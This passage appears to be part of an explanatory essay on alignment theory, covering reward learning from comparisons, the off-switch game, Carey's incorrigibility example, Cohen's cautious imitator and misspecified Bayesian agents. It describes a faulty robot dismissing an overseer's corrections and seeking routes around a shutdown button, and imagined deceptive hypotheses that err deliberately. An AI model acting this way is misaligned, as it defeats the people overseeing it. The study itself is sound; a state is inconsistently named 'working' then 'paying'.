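$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred to answer 2}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two ways in which people violate the Bradley-Terry model. A person can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and different people want different things. Comparing answers in pairs cannot reveal what mixture of preferences a group has, but ranking three or more answers can.

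*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four answers, A to D. People prefer B to D 98% of the time, D to C 94% of the time, and C to B 64% of the time. No set of scores for the answers can reproduce this cycle. By one average of the true comparisons, people lean towards A and B as a group over C and D, but the best-fitting scores favour C and D.

The scores may also misstate how much an answer matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) points out that the Bradley-Terry model infers the size of an improvement from how often people choose the better answer. If 90% of people prefer the answer with better punctuation in one comparison and the answer with the correct drug dose in another, the model treats the two improvements as equally large. The paper also reports experiments in which the model predicted people's direct ratings poorly.

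*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a mistake about what people are judging can lead to the worst possible behaviour. Its example has three states, which we can call waiting, working and enjoying. Waiting gives a reward of 0 per step and lasts ten steps on average. Working gives a reward of −1 and allows the agent to move on to enjoying, which gives a reward of 13 and leads back to waiting. The cycle's average reward is 1 per step.

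Now suppose people judge each state partly by what it leads to, but the AI assumes they judge only the state itself. It learns to assign 0 points to waiting, 10 to paying and 12 to enjoying, up to an added constant. Going round the cycle earns an average of only 1.8 points per step, while paying forever earns 10. The AI therefore keeps paying, at a true cost of 1 per step.

A model that fits people's comparisons of answers well may still fail once an AI optimizes for the model's scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimization leads the AI to produce answers unlike those people compared, so a good fit to the old answers guarantees little about the new ones.

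*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering $\beta$ for comparisons likely to be unreliable. In the cake example, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 reduces the odds for the wrong goal from 3,000:1 to about 2:1, so the AI is less confident but still favors the wrong goal.

### When corrections look like mistakes

An overseer might hope to correct an AI's wrong model of her by giving it orders. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. If the robot is uncertain about what the person wants, it has a reason to wait, because it can learn about her preferences from her decision.

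Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a robot with a wrong model can dismiss the advice of the person overseeing it. In his example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The person knows what the risky action is worth and recommends one of the two actions. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, which makes the robot believe the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. A robot with this error thinks the risky action is always better and that a sensible person would never recommend the safe one. If the person does recommend the safe action, the robot treats the recommendation as a random slip.

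The robot is faulty in 5% of cases, where the risky action is worth −50, and this contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The other 95% contribute at most $0.95 \times 2 = 1.9$, so the total is negative whatever the person does. A shutdown option worth 0 doesn't help, because a faulty robot expects more than 0 from continuing.

The person does better if the programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders. She can recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one. The expected value is then $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$. But if the robot can take a route where the shutdown button doesn't work, a faulty robot will take it, and the expected value is negative again.

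Programmers could instead have the robot first watch the person and act alone only if it predicts her accurately. Carey gives the counterexample of a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one. Because it treats both as the same action, it sees her perform that action every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and then always performs the bad version. He recommends a small, carefully verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors.

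### Imitating the overseer

An AI could avoid inferring goals by simply doing what the person would do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a Bayesian imitator whose hypotheses are possible policies of the person, or demonstrator. At each step, it does the following:

1. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps those that have at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of themselves and everything ranked above them.
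2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses gives it.
3. It uses whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to choose.

If one hypothesis assigns 60% to left and 40% to right, and another assigns 50% to each, the imitator goes left with probability 50%, goes right with probability 40%, and asks for help with probability 10%.

The guarantees assume that the demonstrator's true policy is in the class. If that policy has prior weight $w$, it stays among the leading hypotheses forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. With $\alpha$ set to a hundredth of $w$, this bound is 99%. The imitator asks for help less often over time, and its choices approach the demonstrator's. Events that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge also remain unlikely with the imitator in charge, provided that who chose an action does not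 affect how the demonstrator or the environment responds.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants, using 531,441 hypotheses about her. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator averaged about 487 requests for help per run, and no client left. The theorem guarantees much less than this result. In this example, it limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about $2 \times 10^{50}$ if all the hypotheses start with equal weight.

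When Cohen announced the paper in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, one commenter objected that the number of requests could grow in proportion to $1/w$, and that for a real person the weight $w$ might be less than $2^{-10^{14}}$. The paper suggests first observing the demonstrator for a while to raise the weight. At best, each choice would rule out half of the remaining hypotheses and double the weight of the true one. At one choice per second, raising the weight from $2^{-10^{14}}$ to near 1 would take about three million years.

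Forum critics also doubted that the true policy would be in the class. Cohen argued that the assumption is realistic in theory, because a model of the person need not include the computer that runs the imitator. He accepted that no one could in practice compute every hypothesis simpler than a human brain. A critic replied that the computer does influence the person, since it decides when to ask for help. For example, someone who drives well may crash if the car hands over control while she is sipping a drink.

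The same critic worried about hypotheses that contain an agent with its own aims, which might predict the demonstrator well for years and then deliberately err at a crucial moment. The imitator is safe as long as an honest hypothesis remains among the leaders, because it asks for help when the leading hypotheses disagree. But suppose no hypothesis models the demonstrator completely. The best honest one might accurately predict her opinions about flowers, while a dishonest one accurately predicts her opinions about butter. If butter becomes important in her life, the honest hypothesis could fall out of the leading group. This couldn't happen to a true hypothesis, which never falls too far behind.

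Cohen replied that for every dishonest hypothesis that contains information about butter, there should be an honest one that contains the same information. This is reasonable if the imitator searches all hypotheses up to some complexity, but he acknowledged that a more practical search might miss the honest one. The exchange ended without agreement.

The later paper *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues against several reasons for thinking that an advanced imitator would threaten humanity. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI should avoid anything the person *might* not do, rather than anything it predicts she would not do. The original imitator is cautious in a similar way, since it will not take an action unaided if even one of its leading hypotheses gives that action zero probability.

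Cohen and colleagues concede in the 2021 paper that a computational model of a demonstrator will never match her perfectly. They think it plausible that if the closest hypothesis in the class rarely causes a particular kind of disaster, the imitator will rarely cause it either, but they have not proved this.

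## Would a nearly true hypothesis be good enough?

Maps and weather models are useful without being exactly true. An agent whose prior leaves out the true world might likewise do well with a hypothesis that comes close to it. Whether it would depends on which wrong hypothesis Bayesian learning leads it to believe, and on what happens when it acts on that hypothesis.

### Which wrong hypothesis wins

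The log-loss bound limits a learner's total loss but doesn't identify which hypothesis the learner will come to believe. Berk showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses, even if none of them is true. For independent observations, these are the hypotheses closest to the truth.

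Closeness here means low extra log loss. If outcome $y$ has a true probability of $q(y)$ and a hypothesis gives it $p(y)$, then forecasting with the hypothesis costs, on average per observation,

$$D = \sum_y q(y)\,\log_2 \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

bits more than forecasting with the truth. Statisticians call $D$ the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

Suppose a coin is fair and a learner considers only two hypotheses: that the chance of heads is 0.6, or that it is 0.3. The first has a divergence of 0.029 bits per flip and the second 0.126. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 0.6, and each tail multiplies them by 4/7, so a head and a tail together multiply them by 8/7. If the learner starts at even odds and sees 50 heads in 100 flips, the odds are about 800 to 1 in favour of 0.6. With 100 heads in 200 flips, they are about 630,000 to 1.

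*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) gives a modern proof. By the law of large numbers, each hypothesis's average extra loss approaches its divergence, so the probability of any hypothesis with a larger divergence than the best one shrinks exponentially. Esponda and Pouzo report that later work extends the result to observations that depend on one another. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to classes that no finite list of parameters can describe.

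The learner may need many observations before it favours the closest hypothesis. As *likelihood ratio model selection* (2020) explains, that hypothesis's advantage grows in proportion to the number of observations, while the effect of luck grows with the square root of that number. If the coin landed heads only 40 times in 100, the learner would favour 0.3 by about 350 to 1. When two hypotheses are nearly tied, luck can outweigh the better one's advantage for much longer. The learner can't tell from a very confident posterior whether the evidence or luck produced it.

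### When is the closest hypothesis close enough?

The learner that settles on 0.6 has a usable model for many purposes. If it has to bet on heads or tails at even money, it always picks heads and breaks even in the long run, as it would with any other choice.

But the divergence measures log loss, which may not be what the agent cares about. For example, suppose a machine makes one part a day, red or blue with equal probability, and breaks down on one day in 1,000. The agent has two hypotheses. One is right about the colours but puts the chance of a breakdown at 1 in 100,000 a day. The other is right about the breakdowns but puts the chance of a red part at 60%. The error about breakdowns adds 0.005 bits a day to the log loss and the error about colours adds 0.029, so the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis that underestimates breakdowns a hundredfold. If a part sells for $1 and a breakdown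 costs $10,000, running the machine loses $9 a day on average, but the agent keeps it running because it expects to make 90 cents a day.

Berk's theorem also assumes that observations come from a fixed source, but an agent's actions affect what it observes. Esponda and Pouzo describe a monopolist who can charge $2 or $10. On average she sells 34 units at $2 and 2 units at $10, for revenue of $68 or $20. She assumes that sales fall linearly with price, but the line through both true points is slightly too steep for her hypothesis class. If she always charges $2, her best-fitting line predicts revenue of $100 at the high price, so she raises the price. If she always charges $10, every line that fits her sales predicts revenue of at least $53 at the low price, so she lowers it again.

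Esponda and Pouzo show that her price never settles, but if the share of time she spends at each price does, she charges $10 1/36 of the time. Her average revenue is then only about 2% below the best possible, so in this case a nearly true model is good enough.

An agent that does well under every hypothesis in its class may still do badly when none of them is true. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent with two actions, one of which is always worse. All its hypotheses treat successive observations as independent. It takes the worse action as long as its observations alternate perfectly, and switches permanently at the first deviation. If a fair coin produces the observations, the agent makes only two bad choices on average. If the observations alternate forever, it always makes the bad choice, even though the fair-coin hypothesis is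 a tolerable approximation and implies the right action. The essay acknowledges that this policy seems contrived. An agent that maximized expected reward would avoid it if it knew that its actions didn't affect its observations and considered every finite sequence possible.

### When somebody exploits the gap

Small errors do more harm when someone looks for them. Suppose a person who knows the coin is fair sells the learner, for 55 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar on heads. The learner expects to gain 5 cents but loses 5 cents on average. With a smaller error, the learner would lose less per ticket, but the seller could offer more tickets.

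Sometimes the selection happens without malice. Esponda and Pouzo describe a buyer who offers a price for goods of unknown quality and ignores that owners of better goods turn down low offers. Suppose the goods are worth between $0 and $100 to their owners, with all values equally likely, and $20 more to the buyer. He settles on a price of about $13.33. The goods he gets at that price are worth $26.67 to him on average, and he assumes that a higher price would bring goods of the same quality, when it would actually bring better ones. He makes an average of about $1.78 per offer, but would make $2 if he offered $20.

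Omega, the predictor introduced earlier, selects deliberately. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb imagines two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each with a one in two chance that the answer is yes. Omega asks Bob one of them. Bob may answer or refuse, and he wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong. He calculates that answering is worth

$$0.5 \times 1.10 - 0.5 \times 1 = +0.05$$

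so he answers. But Omega is good at predicting both the correct answers and Bob's. Suppose Bob would say yes to either question, and Omega's predictions are right. The four rows of the table are equally likely.

| Correct answers to A and B | Question Omega asks | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | either | +$1.10 |
| yes, no | B | −$1 |
| no, yes | A | −$1 |
| no, no | either | −$1 |

Bob is wrong three times out of four and loses an average of $0.475 per round. The same happens with any other pair of answers he plans to give.

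Bob is right about each question taken separately, but his prior leaves out the connection between his answers and Omega's choice of question. If he noticed that the correct answer is usually no and started saying no, Omega would pick questions whose answer is yes. As long as Bob thinks the chance of a yes doesn't depend on what he says, he must consider one of the answers at least 50% likely. He will therefore always expect to gain at least 5 cents, so no prior of this kind would lead him to refuse.

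Bob could avoid the loss by believing "whichever answer I give, it will be wrong with probability 3/4". Gelb objects that this gives the world an odd causal structure, since it seems to imply that Bob's answer changes the facts. Bob could make the same forecasts with a less odd hypothesis, that Omega's choice depends on Bob's rule for answering, which existed before Omega chose.

Suppose Bob gives such a hypothesis a starting probability of 1%. Each loss multiplies its odds by 1.5 and each win halves them, so 15 losses in 20 rounds raise its probability to about 12%. Refusing becomes the better choice at about 9.5%, so Bob can stop after those 20 rounds, having lost around $9.50.

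The example shows that a gap in a prior can harm an agent when somebody exploits it. It doesn't show that Bob is too small to hold a true hypothesis about the game, because the one he needs fits in a sentence and takes almost no computing. But an agent in a richer world may not be able to list in advance all the ways others could exploit its errors.

### Claiming only part of the truth

An agent can also claim only that the world has some property, as in Appel and Kosoy's example where every other bit is 0, instead of looking for the closest complete hypothesis. An infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses are sets of probability distributions, and it judges each action by the worst expected result in the set. Gelb applies this to Ingrid, who takes Bob's place. Ingrid claims only that each question has a one in two chance of a yes, and leaves open how Omega chooses between the questions. Whatever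 answers she plans to give, the set contains a distribution in which Omega chooses to her disadvantage, so she values answering at less than zero and refuses.

This response doesn't remove the need for good approximations. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand and expects the worst from everything it cannot explain. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. If these surprises are worth more than avoiding a burn, none of the agent's hypotheses accounts for so much good luck, and the guarantee no longer rules out touching the stove. The essay concludes that the agent's claims must still describe the good things in its world fairly closely. A commenter replied that a natural learning algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile,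 but the author still considers the problem real.

### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a simple infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with ordinary Bayesian ones.

In one test, an agent repeatedly chose between two slot machines that paid either 1 or nothing. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change before every pull, perhaps to the agent's disadvantage. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second machine, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4 per pull. At worst, it averaged 0.3 less per pull than it would have with the first machine. A Bayesian agent that was certain the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.4 chose the first machine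 and could average 0.5 less per pull than it would have with the second. But Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent that considered all the allowed probabilities equally likely would also have chosen the second machine.

They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a separate $1 prize behind. The infra-Bayesian agent correctly left the $1 behind whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so this tested its decision rule and not its learning.

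The most informative test involved a trap. One machine paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, but not in "safe" ones, the better-paying machine also had a small chance of costing the agent 1,000. The reported losses imply that this chance was 1% per pull and that each run lasted 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which machine paid better, but it prepared for the worse case instead of assigning a probability to the world being risky.

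The table shows results for agents that always took the action they currently valued most. Regret is measured against the best policy for an agent that knew the world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th-percentile regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
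| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

A Bayesian agent that gives risky worlds a probability of 1% expects to lose about 0.1 per pull to the trap, which is less than the 0.4 it gains from the machine with the higher reward. It therefore keeps pulling until the first catastrophe. Thompson sampling hardly helped, with a catastrophe rate of 64.5%. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided this mistake without having to estimate how common risky worlds were, but in the mostly safe worlds its caution made its median regret about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's.

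Aryal and colleagues call the 1% prior severely misspecified, but it is realizable in the sense used here because it gives the true kind of world a positive probability. The trap experiment therefore measures the harm from a badly weighted prior and doesn't test what happens when the prior excludes the true kind of world.
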